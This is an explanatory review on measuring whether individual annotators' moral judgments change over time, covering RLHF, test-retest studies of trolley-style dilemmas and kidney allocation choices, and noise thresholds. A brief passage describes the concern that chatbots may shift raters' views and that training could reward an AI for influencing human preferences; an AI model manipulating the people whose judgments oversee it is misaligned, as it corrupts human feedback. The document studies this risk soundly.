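# Tracking the Moral Judgments of Individual Annotators over Time

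## What is being tracked, and what can move a rating

Developers of AI systems pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge text, images and the answers that AI models produce. Some of the questions are moral, such as whether an action is acceptable or which of two replies to a family dilemma is better. Tracking moral judgments over time means asking the same raters the same moral questions on several occasions and comparing each rater's later answers with their earlier ones. The reason for doing this is fairly new. Raters use AI systems in their own lives, and this may shift their moral judgments.

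### Who raters are and where their judgments go

Some raters do short paid tasks on crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific, while others are specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the labour platform Mercor places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors and lawyers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced on the website ConductAtlas, lists the work as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour). Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as naming labelling services and paid contractors among its sources of training data for the earlier Claude 4 models.

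The usual route from a rater's judgment into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out step by step. A rater sees a prompt and two answers, *a* and *b*, and marks the better one. From many such marks the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The scores have to reproduce the raters' choices through the formula

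P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 60% of raters prefer *a*, its score must be about 0.4 higher than *b*'s. The developer then adjusts the language model to give answers that score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

Raters also test finished models. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 58% had done so to evaluate model outputs and 38% to train models. Some ratings are explicitly moral. For the dataset *MM-SCALE* (2026), annotators looked at an image with a described action, such as confessing to a theft and returning the stolen goods, and rated the action's moral acceptability on a five-point scale.

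### No answer key

An employer can check whether a rater of factual questions has grown careless by slipping in a few questions with known answers. A similar check works on AI judges. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of items with human labels, has the AI judge rescore them at regular intervals, and tests whether the gap between its scores and the labels has changed. Because the items and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can change the gap. When Li swapped one version of a judge model for another, the method detected the swap in all 60 runs.

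Li can use human labels as the standard because the AI judge is supposed to agree with people. A person who rates moral questions has no such standard. If she departs from the majority, or from what she answered last spring, she may have made a mistake or reached a better judgment. Comparing her new answer with her first will show whether it changed, but not whether the change was for the worse. An AI judge can also score an item again with no memory of having scored it before, which a human rater can't be relied on to do.

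### The worry about a loop

One worry is that chatbots could change the moral views of the raters whose labels train later models. Suppose a rater asks a chatbot whether she owes money to a brother who gambles, finds the reasoning persuasive, and comes to weigh such cases a little more as the chatbot does. Some months later, she compares two answers from a newer model to a question about family duty and chooses the one closer to her new view. Many other raters have been talking to the same few chatbots, so their views may have shifted in the same direction. The developer trains on their labels as if they were independent human judgments, and the resulting model advises the next round of raters.

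*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) names this possibility, as well as the cruder one that annotators hand their work to an AI model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the loop mathematically, with one AI system and *N* − 1 people all estimating the same unknown quantity. The AI system learns from each person with weight λ₁, each person gives the AI system's estimate weight λ₂, and nobody corrects for the AI system's estimate already containing their own. People therefore count their own opinions twice. Once (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, the group settles with growing confidence on a false value. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

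That condition is easy to meet, though Qiu and colleagues add that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge counteract the effect. The theorem also concerns a quantity with a true value, which a moral question may lack, but the problem of double counting still applies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the further concern that training methods that treat preferences as fixed may implicitly reward an AI system for influencing them.

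Averaging over a large pool of raters removes errors that are independent and centred on a stable view, but not a persistent shift in one direction, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. In the pair above, 60% of raters prefer *a*. Suppose that half the raters shift, so that only 40% of that half still prefer it. The pool now splits evenly, and the reward model learns to score the two answers equally, however many labels the developer buys. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk were writing about stress, not chatbots, and they offer a hypothesis about raters, without measurements, but the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the shift.

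*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the first link, that raters take moral advice from AI at all. The study recruited 121 people on Prolific, who each read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas and chose which one to consult. The most popular chatbot, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values to the opposite decision. So at least some people in this labour pool are willing to hear a case against the verdict their values favour. When participants considered new, hypothetical tasks, they declined to consult any of the three chatbots in only 12% of choices. The study measured whom participants would ask, not whether they changed their minds.

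Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 6% of sampled Claude conversations as requests for personal guidance. Most concerned health, careers, relationships or money. Ethics was a small separate category, though questions about relationships are often moral too. Anthropic notes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

### Why the same people have to answer twice

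A group's average rating doesn't reliably show whether individual raters have changed their minds. Suppose 100 raters judge an item on a seven-point scale, and half answer 5 and half answer 4, for an average of 4.5. If six months later everyone who said 5 says 4 and vice versa, every rater has moved but the average is still 4.5. If instead nobody changes their mind, but 20 newcomers who answer 4 replace 20 of the raters who answered 5, the average falls to 4.3. Turnover in labelling work is high enough for this second case to matter.

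Comparing heavy and light users of AI at a single moment doesn't help much either. If heavy users judge lying more leniently, AI use may have made them lenient, or lenient people may have started using AI sooner. Following the same people over time at least shows which came first.

An *anchor item* is a moral question that is put to the same person on several occasions without changing in substance. A *wave* is one round of questioning. *Within-person change* is the difference between one person's answers to the same item at two waves. *AI exposure* is how much a person uses AI systems and for what. It is logged if it comes from usage records and reported if the person states it.

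Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of a rater's exposure to moral advice. Two raters who each use one for an hour a day have very different exposure if one is debugging code and the other is talking through a divorce. The advice can also change over time. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that the moral reasoning of language models can shift markedly from one version to the next, so a rater may get different advice in autumn than in spring.

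Raters' use of AI in their own lives also differs from AI use within the rating task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), some annotators saw a language model's suggestions next to the material they were labelling, which can change the label without changing the annotator's views. Crowdworkers also paste task questions into chatbots, and 44 of the 100 experienced researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues had noticed answers produced this way. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) used supervised writing sessions to discourage annotators from using outside AI tools. This supervision doesn't affect annotators' use of chatbots outside the sessions.

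### Four parts of one rating

It helps to think of a rater's answer to an anchor item at wave *t* as a sum:

Yₜ = V + Cₜ + Aₜ + Nₜ

V is the rater's standing view when the study begins. C is lasting change in that view since then. A is the effect of having been asked before, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. N is momentary noise: mood, tiredness, a misread word. At the first wave C and A are zero by definition, so the within-person change between two waves is

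Y₂ − Y₁ = C₂ + A₂ + (N₂ − N₁).

Comparing the same person's ratings over time cancels out their standing view, along with any stable difference between raters, such as upbringing, religion or a habit of giving high marks. This is the main gain from following individuals. The other influences on a rating remain mixed together.

In an invented item, a nurse tells a grieving family that the patient felt no pain, though she does not know this. Raters score how acceptable this is from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely). One rater answers 5 in March and 4 in June. Each row below is enough on its own to explain both answers.

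| What happened | V | C₂ | A₂ | N₁ | N₂ | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Having been asked before | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Momentary noise | 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

In the first row, she discussed a white lie of her own with a chatbot in April. The chatbot argued for honesty, and she now thinks less well of comforting lies. A bereavement or a novel could have changed her view in the same way and led to the same rating. In the second row, being asked the question changed her view. She had never considered such a case, answered quickly, kept thinking about it on the way home and settled on a stricter view. Without the March survey, she would still have said 5 in June. In the third row, her view was 4 all along, but she was in a forgiving mood in March.

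The parts can also cancel each other out. If a lasting change lowers the rating by 1 but a good mood in June raises it by 1, the rating is 5 both times, so an unchanged rating doesn't prove that the annotator's view is unchanged.

Telling the rows apart takes more data than the two numbers. Asking the item twice within a short time gives an idea of the noise, which is considerable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) saw participants reverse their own choices between identical scenarios. Asking the item in June to new people who otherwise resemble the March group shows how people answer when they haven't been asked before. A third wave helps to distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones, which matters particularly for advice. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, advice from robots shifted people's moral choices for a while, but people often went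 back towards their initial preferences when they received different input. A shift that has worn off by the next wave counts as noise, even though AI caused it.

A lasting change in an annotator's judgments can reflect learning as well as damage, and a fall from 5 to 4 looks the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes in moral reasoning and to ignore those that come from lapses of attention or bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real conversations with AI, similarly counts it as learning rather than value distortion when a user reflects on an AI system's perspective and comes to hold the new view as authentically their own.

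### The study that nobody seems to have published

A complete study would have the same working raters judge the same moral items over several waves, and would record each rater's own use of AI. Searches of preprints and of the medical database PubMed, repeated in October 2026, found no such study. A labelling company could hold such data privately.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It put the same 20 dilemmas to 124 people from Prolific three times. Participants first answered alone. A week later, each was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences, and discussed every dilemma with it before answering. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules and by nearly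 1 in how strongly they leaned towards consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

Random assignment makes it hard to attribute those gaps to mood or to repeated questioning in general. However, the last wave reused the dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot, so some of them may have repeated the answers they remembered giving that day. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this. Their three-wave experiment also had no group without a chatbot. A second experiment did, but it questioned everyone only once. The researchers also chose to have participants work through twenty dilemmas in a row with a chatbot built to argue for a single moral theory, which is much more exposure than a rater would get in ordinary use.

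*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also followed up with its participants after about two weeks, but they were 47 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, not working raters. Beyond these experiments, each study provides only part of the evidence. Some researchers repeated moral questions without recording AI use, and others had paid annotators label the same material again. Long-running surveys have measured how being asked before affects people's answers, and a few studies have linked survey answers to logs of real chatbot use.

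## Sacrificial dilemmas judged three times, a week apart

People's moral answers change from week to week even when nobody is trying to change them, and researchers studying AI influence need to know by how much. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured this for sacrificial dilemmas, in which a character can save several people at the cost of one other person's life. In one of the six dilemmas, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can push a switch that sends it into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient during a routine operation to get organs for five others. The other four involve a shark, a large man on a footbridge, a group of hostages, and a baby whose crying could lead soldiers to a hiding place. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do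 it"), with 4 labelled "Neither".

The researchers recruited 461 people in the US and UK through Prolific and paid them a dollar for each of three waves, spaced 6 to 8 days apart. Participants rated the same dilemmas in every wave, but the researchers changed the characters' names between waves to make the stories harder to recognise. Each wave also included an attention check, a story written like the dilemmas that ended with an instruction to pick a particular answer. After excluding everyone who dropped out or failed a check, the researchers had 288 people for the comparison of two waves and 241 for all three. People who fail attention checks probably also give less consistent ratings, so an employer who keeps everyone can expect somewhat more instability than the researchers found.

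Rehren (2020) had already analysed the same data in his master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*. The thesis dates from December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT came out, so the people whose judgments changed had not used it.

### How much the ratings moved

The *test-retest correlation* is the correlation across people between their first and later answers to the same item. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the later ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also counted shifts (any change in a rating) and reversals (shifts from one side of the midpoint to the other). These are their results for the first two waves.

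| Dilemma | Correlation | Shifted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition (hostages) | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Mean | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of all ratings changed within a week, by 1.9 points on average. The 14% that reversed moved by 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Another 6% moved off the midpoint and 5% moved onto it. The changes were spread across most participants. Only 5% gave all six dilemmas the same ratings both times, and 54% reversed at least one.

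The surgeon's case shows that a correlation can't replace a count of changes. Fewer people changed their rating of it than of any other dilemma, yet its correlation is below average. Most participants probably condemned the surgeon both times, and when nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few large changes can lower the correlation. A more important problem for tracking raters is that the correlation can stay high even when everyone's ratings change. If every rater took advice from the same chatbot and came to rate every act exactly one point lower, their positions relative to each other would stay the same, and so would the correlation. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that their views were stable.

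Ratings were somewhat steadier between the second and third waves, with a mean correlation of 0.74, 43% shifts and 12% reversals. Dropout among less consistent people doesn't explain the rise, because in Rehren's thesis the 241 people who completed all three waves had a correlation of only 0.67 over the first gap. Having been asked before may have made participants more consistent, either because they had settled on an answer or because they remembered their last one, since a story about a shark is easy to recognize even with a new name in it. The confidence intervals for 0.67 and 0.74 overlap, though, so the rise could also be chance.

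Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether repetition makes people more confident and their ratings more extreme. Of the rating changes that didn't cross the midpoint, 45% were towards the extreme (confidence interval 40% to 50%). Confidence doesn't seem to explain much of the change in ratings.

### Other moral questions, and longer gaps

Sacrificial dilemmas are hard by design, which might make people's answers to them unusually unstable. Rehren's thesis compares their retest figures with those for two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which people rate by how far they agree. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire does the same for seven areas, such as family and property. The questionnaire figures come from Graham and colleagues (2011), Curry and colleagues (2019), and Rehren's own calculations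 from data that Hatemi and colleagues (2019) had made public. The dilemma results can also be compared with an earlier dilemma study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer and colleagues, 2017), which asked 122 adults for yes-or-no verdicts on two occasions.

| Study | What people judged | People | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Six dilemmas, singly | 288 | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 |
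| Helzer and colleagues | Five dilemmas, averaged | 122 | At least 8 days | 0.66 |
| Curry and colleagues | Moral Foundations | 137 | 30 days | 0.46–0.75 |
| Curry and colleagues | Morality-as-Cooperation | 137 | 30 days | 0.66–0.87 |
| Graham and colleagues | Moral Foundations | 123 | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 |
| Hatemi and colleagues | Moral Foundations | 127 | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 |
| Hatemi and colleagues | Moral Foundations | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 |

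The dilemmas sit in the middle of the range. More surprisingly, the time between answers seems to matter little. Answers given two and a half years apart correlate about as well as answers given a week apart. If the changes from one week to the next were mostly lasting, they would add up over the years and the correlations would fall. The correlations don't fall, which suggests that most of the instability appears within days and grows very little after that.

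This comparison is rough because the people and the questions differ. Graham's and Curry's groups each answered the same questionnaire twice, about a month apart, and their test-retest correlations on harm and fairness still differ by about 0.2. Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed attitudes on 19 topics in five longitudinal studies and found that the more people regarded an attitude as moral, the more stable it was. This held even after controlling for how certain people were and how important they found the topic, although the strength of the effect varied by topic. Anchor items that raters see as moral questions may therefore be less noisy than items they see as puzzles.

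### Did people change their minds for reasons?

A participant who changed their verdict on the gas leak on the bus after thinking about it has not made a mistake. To find out how many of the changes came from such reflection, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether changes persisted, whether reflective people changed their verdicts more often, and whether participants said they had changed their minds.

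The researchers expected reasoned changes to last. But people who had shifted on a dilemma between the first two waves had 3.11 times the odds of shifting on it again between the second and third. For reversals, which they later called revisions, the odds ratio was 4.94. They concluded that changes did not generally persist, which is evidence against reasons being the main cause of the changes.

Noise can produce such a result. Suppose a rater's view is fixed, but her answers vary at random, with a 5 80% of the time and a 4 the rest. If her rating changed between the first two waves, it has a 50% chance of changing again in the third, because an unusual answer in the second wave, such as a 4 between two 5s, creates two changes. If her rating didn't change between the first two waves, the chance is 24%. The resulting odds ratio is 3.25, close to the 3.11 in the study.

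But reasoned change can also produce a high ratio. Suppose half the participants never think about the dilemmas and never change their ratings, while the other half reflect on them every week and move from 3 to 4 to 5 as they gradually come to accept an argument. Everyone who shifts once then shifts again, and no one shifts back. So a higher chance of shifting again doesn't by itself show that the first shift was noise. The test also has to check whether the second shift reversed the first or continued it.

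In his thesis, Rehren did take direction into account when he used each person's first change to predict their second. He found a slope of −0.39 (confidence interval −0.43 to −0.34), so someone whose rating rose by two points between the first two waves tended to fall back by about 0.8 by the third. The slope would be 0 if all changes were lasting and unrelated to each other, and −0.5 if they were all noise, equally strong at every wave. It would be −0.5 because half of the variance in the first change would come from noise in the second answer, which the third answer undoes on average, and half from noise in the first answer, which doesn't affect the second change. By this arithmetic, a slope of −0.39 means that about 78% of the variance in the first change was noise and 22% was lasting change.

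Even the 22% may be too high. The correlations of 0.67 and 0.74 suggest that people's first answers were noisier than their later ones. If noise made up 40% of the variance at the first wave and 26% at the other two, it would produce both correlations and a slope of −0.26/0.66, or −0.39, without any lasting change. So Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong are probably right that most changes did not last, but the evidence for this is the slope in the thesis, not the odds ratios in the article. Rehren points out, though, that participants could have changed their minds for good reasons and then, on further reflection, changed them back.

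The test of reflective people used three scales, which measured open-minded thinking, enjoyment of mental effort, and performance on short maths problems with a tempting wrong answer. None of them predicted who would shift. Two predicted revisions, but weakly and in opposite directions. The odds of a revision were 1.18 times as high when enjoyment of effort was one standard deviation higher, and 0.84 times as high when the maths score was one standard deviation higher. This is weak evidence either way, because the enjoyment scale had poor internal consistency (0.47, where 1 is the maximum) and an open-minded person doesn't necessarily think about the dilemmas during the week between sessions.

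Of the 241 participants, 46.5% said they had thought about or discussed a dilemma outside the study, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. Those who reported changing their mind accounted for 16.7% of the shifts between the first two waves and 16.3% of those between the next two. For revisions, the shares were about 19%.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take these figures to mean that reasons explain only a small part of the instability. The roughly 16% of people who said they had changed their minds made about 16% of the shifts, so they shifted hardly more than anyone else. The question covered all six dilemmas and two weeks at once, which may have made the answers less precise. Even so, a study of AI influence shouldn't rely on raters to notice when a chatbot has changed their views.

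All three tests could have confirmed that reasons played a role, as Rehren says, but none could rule it out. He suggests giving participants arguments against some of their judgments between waves and checking whether those judgments change more than the rest. Lyu and colleagues later did something similar with chatbots.

### How far one rater has to move

A test-retest correlation makes it possible to calculate how large a change in one person's answer must be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. Take the standard deviation of the ratings across people as the unit. If the correlation is *r*, and all the instability is noise, then noise accounts for 1 − *r* of the variance in each answer. The difference between two answers contains the noise of both, so its variance is 2(1 − *r*). When nothing but noise is at work, and the noise follows a bell curve, 95% of differences fall within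 1.96 standard deviations of zero. For *r* = 0.66 the threshold is therefore

1.96 × √(2(1 − 0.66)) ≈ 1.62 standard deviations.

Judging from the number and size of the shifts in the dilemma study, one standard deviation was about two points on the seven-point scale. This puts the threshold at about 3.2 points. Because ratings are whole numbers, a rater has to move by at least four points, for example from 2 to 6. A drop from 5 to 4, like that of the rater who judged the nurse's white lie, is far too small to count. The threshold also varies by item, and is 1.41 standard deviations for the baby dilemma and 1.86 for the gas leak.

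A rater who exceeds the threshold may still not have changed her view. Out of 1,000 raters with fixed views, about 50 would exceed it on any given item by chance. But the calculation treats every change during the week as noise, so the threshold is too strict if some of those changes were real.

If the noise in a person's six answers is independent, averaging them cancels some of it and lowers the threshold by a factor of √6, to about 0.66 item standard deviations. In the dilemma study, a rater would just reach this threshold by becoming 1.3 points stricter on average across the six dilemmas.

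Independence is a strong assumption, because a rater who is tired or angry in the second wave may judge all six acts more harshly, and one who has started to avoid the ends of the scale will do so on every item. Averaging doesn't remove noise that the items share. If the noise in any two of a person's answers on the same day correlates at 0.3, the threshold for six items is 1.04 standard deviations rather than 0.66, and adding items on that day could never bring it below 0.89. Spreading the questions over several days would help more, provided the rater's mood changes from day to day.

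Helzer's result gives some reason for caution here. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say they replicated it, since both studies found a correlation of 0.66. But they averaged six correlations, each for a single dilemma, while Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers and then correlated the averages. If the dilemmas draw on a common moral outlook and the noise is independent, an average should be more stable than the single answers in it. The two figures may still match because single yes-or-no answers were much less stable than ratings on a seven-point scale, or because the noise in each person's answers ran in the same direction. Either way, Helzer's correlation already includes any benefit of averaging. Putting it into the formula gives a threshold of 1.62 standard deviations of the averaged score, and dividing this by √5 would count that benefit twice.

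Change is easier to detect in a group's average than in one rater, because noise that is independent across people mostly cancels in the average. With 288 raters and one item, an average change of about 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.2 points, would be detectable. The gaps that remained at the end of Lyu and colleagues' chatbot experiment were several times larger, though they were measured on composite scores. A change that large in one rater's judgment of a single item would still be well within the noise. A study of this kind could quite easily find that heavy AI users' judgments had shifted on average without being able to identify any one rater whose judgments had.

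### Noise in the survey or in the person

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open what the instability is. It may be measurement error, with people holding stable views that the survey measures badly. Online participants may not take a story about a shark as seriously as they would a real emergency, and a dollar a week is little incentive to read closely. In the second wave, 68 of the 356 people who returned failed the attention check, and others may have passed it while skimming the rest. Some of the largest changes look like mistakes. Only 8% of participants reversed their rating of the surgeon, but those who did moved by 4.6 points on average, as one would expect if some had misread which end of the scale meant "should not".

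Two further studies by Helzer and colleagues, with 130 and 327 people, support the view that individuals have a stable underlying outlook. Each participant made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect how willing people are to sacrifice one person for several. Participants largely kept their positions relative to one another, and the researchers describe the aggregated decisions as nearly perfectly consistent. Averaging would not produce that consistency if people had no settled outlook.

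The other possibility is that the judgments themselves are unstable. A person can generally lean towards saving the greater number without a settled view on whether to push a particular switch. Her answer may then depend on how tired she is, what she has just been feeling, or what the people around her think. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list such influences but did not test them, and they note conflicting findings on several, including tiredness and alcohol. Many participants changed a few ratings each, as one would expect if passing influences affect everyone now and then, but occasional inattention would produce the same pattern.

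Both explanations are compatible with a stable outlook and unstable single answers, and the threshold of 1.62 standard deviations is the same under either, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is careless reading, better pay, clearer scales and more realistic cases should raise the correlation. If people are really undecided, better questions won't help much, and it would be a mistake to treat one answer as the rater's view. A researcher who used a single dilemma to classify people as supporters or opponents of the sacrifice would classify about one in seven differently a week later, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider unacceptable.

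Two or three answers per person are too few to tell these explanations apart. Someone who has a firm view but sometimes misreads the question should give the same answer nearly every time, while someone who is undecided should keep splitting her answers between the two sides. A researcher has to ask each rater the same question many times to see which pattern her answers follow.

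## Kidney allocation choices repeated over five and ten sessions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how steady one person's moral choices are by asking people the same questions up to ten times in two weeks. Each question described two invented patients who both needed a kidney, and participants chose who should get the only one available. Six of these pairs recurred across sessions, with only the order of presentation changed.

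Two small studies, each with fewer than 50 participants, asked people to choose between the same pairs of patients repeatedly. On some pairs, which were called uncontroversial, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, while others divided people. In the second study, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on uncontroversial pairs and about 86 to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Choices were also less stable when decisions were slower and more difficult.

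The contrast between easy and hard pairs helps show whether unstable answers come from careless reading or real indecision, which the dilemma study left open. Someone who clicks without reading will stray from her usual answer as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Participants strayed on only about 1% of the easy pairs, so clicking without reading can't explain much of the 12 to 14% on the hard ones. Skimming is harder to rule out. A participant who takes in only three facts about each patient will still give her usual answer when nearly everything favours the same patient, but on a balanced pair her answer may depend on which three facts she noticed.

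### What a stability of 86% means

*Response stability* is the share of presentations of an item on which a person gives the answer that person gives most often. A figure of 86% sounds high, but it makes conflicts between two answers look rarer than they are. Two answers from the same rater conflict if the earlier one is her usual answer and the later one isn't, or the other way round. If her answers are independent of each other, the probability of this is

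2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24.

A researcher who asked her once in March and once in June would therefore see a change about one time in four, even if her view had stayed the same. The 14% of dilemma ratings that crossed the midpoint within a week is also a rate of change between two answers, so it indicates less instability than hers. It corresponds to a response stability of about 92%.

For a group whose members average 86%, the rate of conflict is somewhat lower than 24%, because some members rarely change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues report a spread of 14 to 15 percentage points around their averages. If this is a standard deviation, two answers from a randomly chosen participant would conflict about 20% of the time.

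Response stability can't fall below 50%, because the usual answer is by definition the one a person gives at least half the time. Someone who chooses between two patients by tossing a coin will usually favour one by chance, and will score 62% on average over ten presentations and 66% over six. So a score in the sixties can mean that a person has no view, and the scores of people who answered different numbers of times aren't strictly comparable.

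A large advantage of repetition is that it can reveal a change in one person's view of one item. If a researcher knows from earlier sessions that a rater picks Patient A 86% of the time, the researcher can ask her ten more times to see whether her view has changed. If it hasn't, she will pick Patient B four or more times in only about 4% of such series. Four Bs would be fairly good evidence of a shift, but a single B would not, because each answer has a 14% chance of being B even if her view is the same. The calculation assumes that her answers are independent and that the researcher knows the 86% precisely, which would take dozens of answers.

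### Asking twice in one sitting

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues repeated the design on a larger scale. The group included most of the team behind the earlier kidney studies. They invited people to five sessions of about 22 minutes each, on average 45 hours apart, and paid them $12 an hour. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features: child dependents, years of life gained from the transplant, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney.

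Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, in which one of the two patients was certain to reject the kidney and would gain no years of life from it. Only 404 of them provided at least three valid sessions, and the results cover this group. Of the 404, 318 provided at least four valid sessions and 132 provided all five.

Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more pairs, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In one of these, a childless, obese patient who didn't drink and had no convictions competed with a parent of three who was of normal weight, had one drink a day and had committed two violent crimes. In the last two pairs, four features favoured each patient. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right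 to make the pairs harder to recognise. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often on the two easiest.

A researcher can separate momentary noise from slower change by presenting a pair twice in one sitting. In this invented example, two raters each judge the same pair ten times.

| Rater | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Response stability |
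|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed her mind | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | 60% |
| Can't decide | A, B | B, A | A, B | A, A | B, A | 60% |

Both raters chose Patient A six times in ten, so they have the same response stability. But the rater who changed her mind gave consistent answers within every session, while the undecided rater gave conflicting answers in four of the five. A researcher who asked only once per session could easily confuse them.

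The same comparison works as a calculation for a large group. Let *w* be the share of conflicting answers within a session, *b* the share between two sessions, and *c* the probability that a person's view has flipped from one session to the other. If the view is the same, the answers conflict with probability *w*. If it has flipped, they conflict with probability 1 − *w*. Therefore *b* = (1 − *c*)*w* + *c*(1 − *w*), which gives

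*c* = (*b* − *w*) / (1 − 2*w*).

If participants contradicted themselves as often within a session as between sessions, none of their views would have flipped between sessions. If they contradicted themselves 10% of the time within a session and 18% of the time between sessions, about 10% of their views would have flipped.

Two things could distort this estimate. Participants may recognise a pair they saw ten minutes earlier and repeat their answer, which would make *w* too low and *c* too high. A bad mood can also last a whole session, and the formula would count its effect on their answers as a flipped view. A third session would help distinguish the two, since a view that has really changed should still be there two days later.

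Keswani and colleagues report a single stability score that combines both kinds of repetition, rather than a separate rate for each. This is a pity, because their design is well suited to the question. Their data are public, so someone else could calculate the two rates.

### Comparing a person's decision rules

Six repeated pairs cover only a small part of how someone makes decisions, so Keswani and colleagues also looked at whether the rule behind each participant's choices had changed. They call this *model stability* and measured it in three steps.

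First, they took one participant's 60 choices from one session and fitted a logistic model to them. Such a model gives every feature a weight β, and predicts the choice from the weighted differences between the patients:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ β × (feature of A − feature of B)).

Developers use the same formula to train reward models, but here a patient's score is a weighted sum of eight features. A participant who cares a lot about children gets a large weight on dependents, and one who ignores working hours gets a weight near zero on that feature.

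Next, they had the models from two of the participant's sessions predict her choice for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and counted how often the predictions agreed. Finally, they corrected for chance, because two unrelated models that each pick Patient A half the time will agree on half the pairs anyway. The corrected score is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two sessions' models agree on 85% of pairs and chance agreement is 50%, model stability is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

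Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was −0.12, which means time accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in the ranks. With so many pairs of sessions, this correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The level of model stability is hard to interpret without a baseline. Sixty choices are not many for estimating eight weights, so even a participant who applied a constant rule would have somewhat different estimated weights in each session, and Keswani and colleagues don't report how well the models of such a participant would agree. The decline over time is better evidence of real change, since every session had the same number of choices and the estimation error should be about as large for sessions two days apart as for sessions eight days apart. But the longest gaps always compare a participant's earliest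 session with one of her last. By then she had judged a couple of hundred more pairs of patients, and that practice, rather than the passing of a week, may have changed her rule.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants into four groups at the median of each measure. They then used the *entropy* of the weights to examine how many features each group relied on. Entropy is −Σ *q* ln *q*, where *q* is a feature's share of the total importance. It is 0 for someone who decides by a single feature, 0.69 for someone who relies equally on two, and 2.08 for someone who relies equally on all eight.

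| Answers | Model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a simple rule and relied more and more on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a more complex rule and simplified it in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with weights that differed a lot between sessions |

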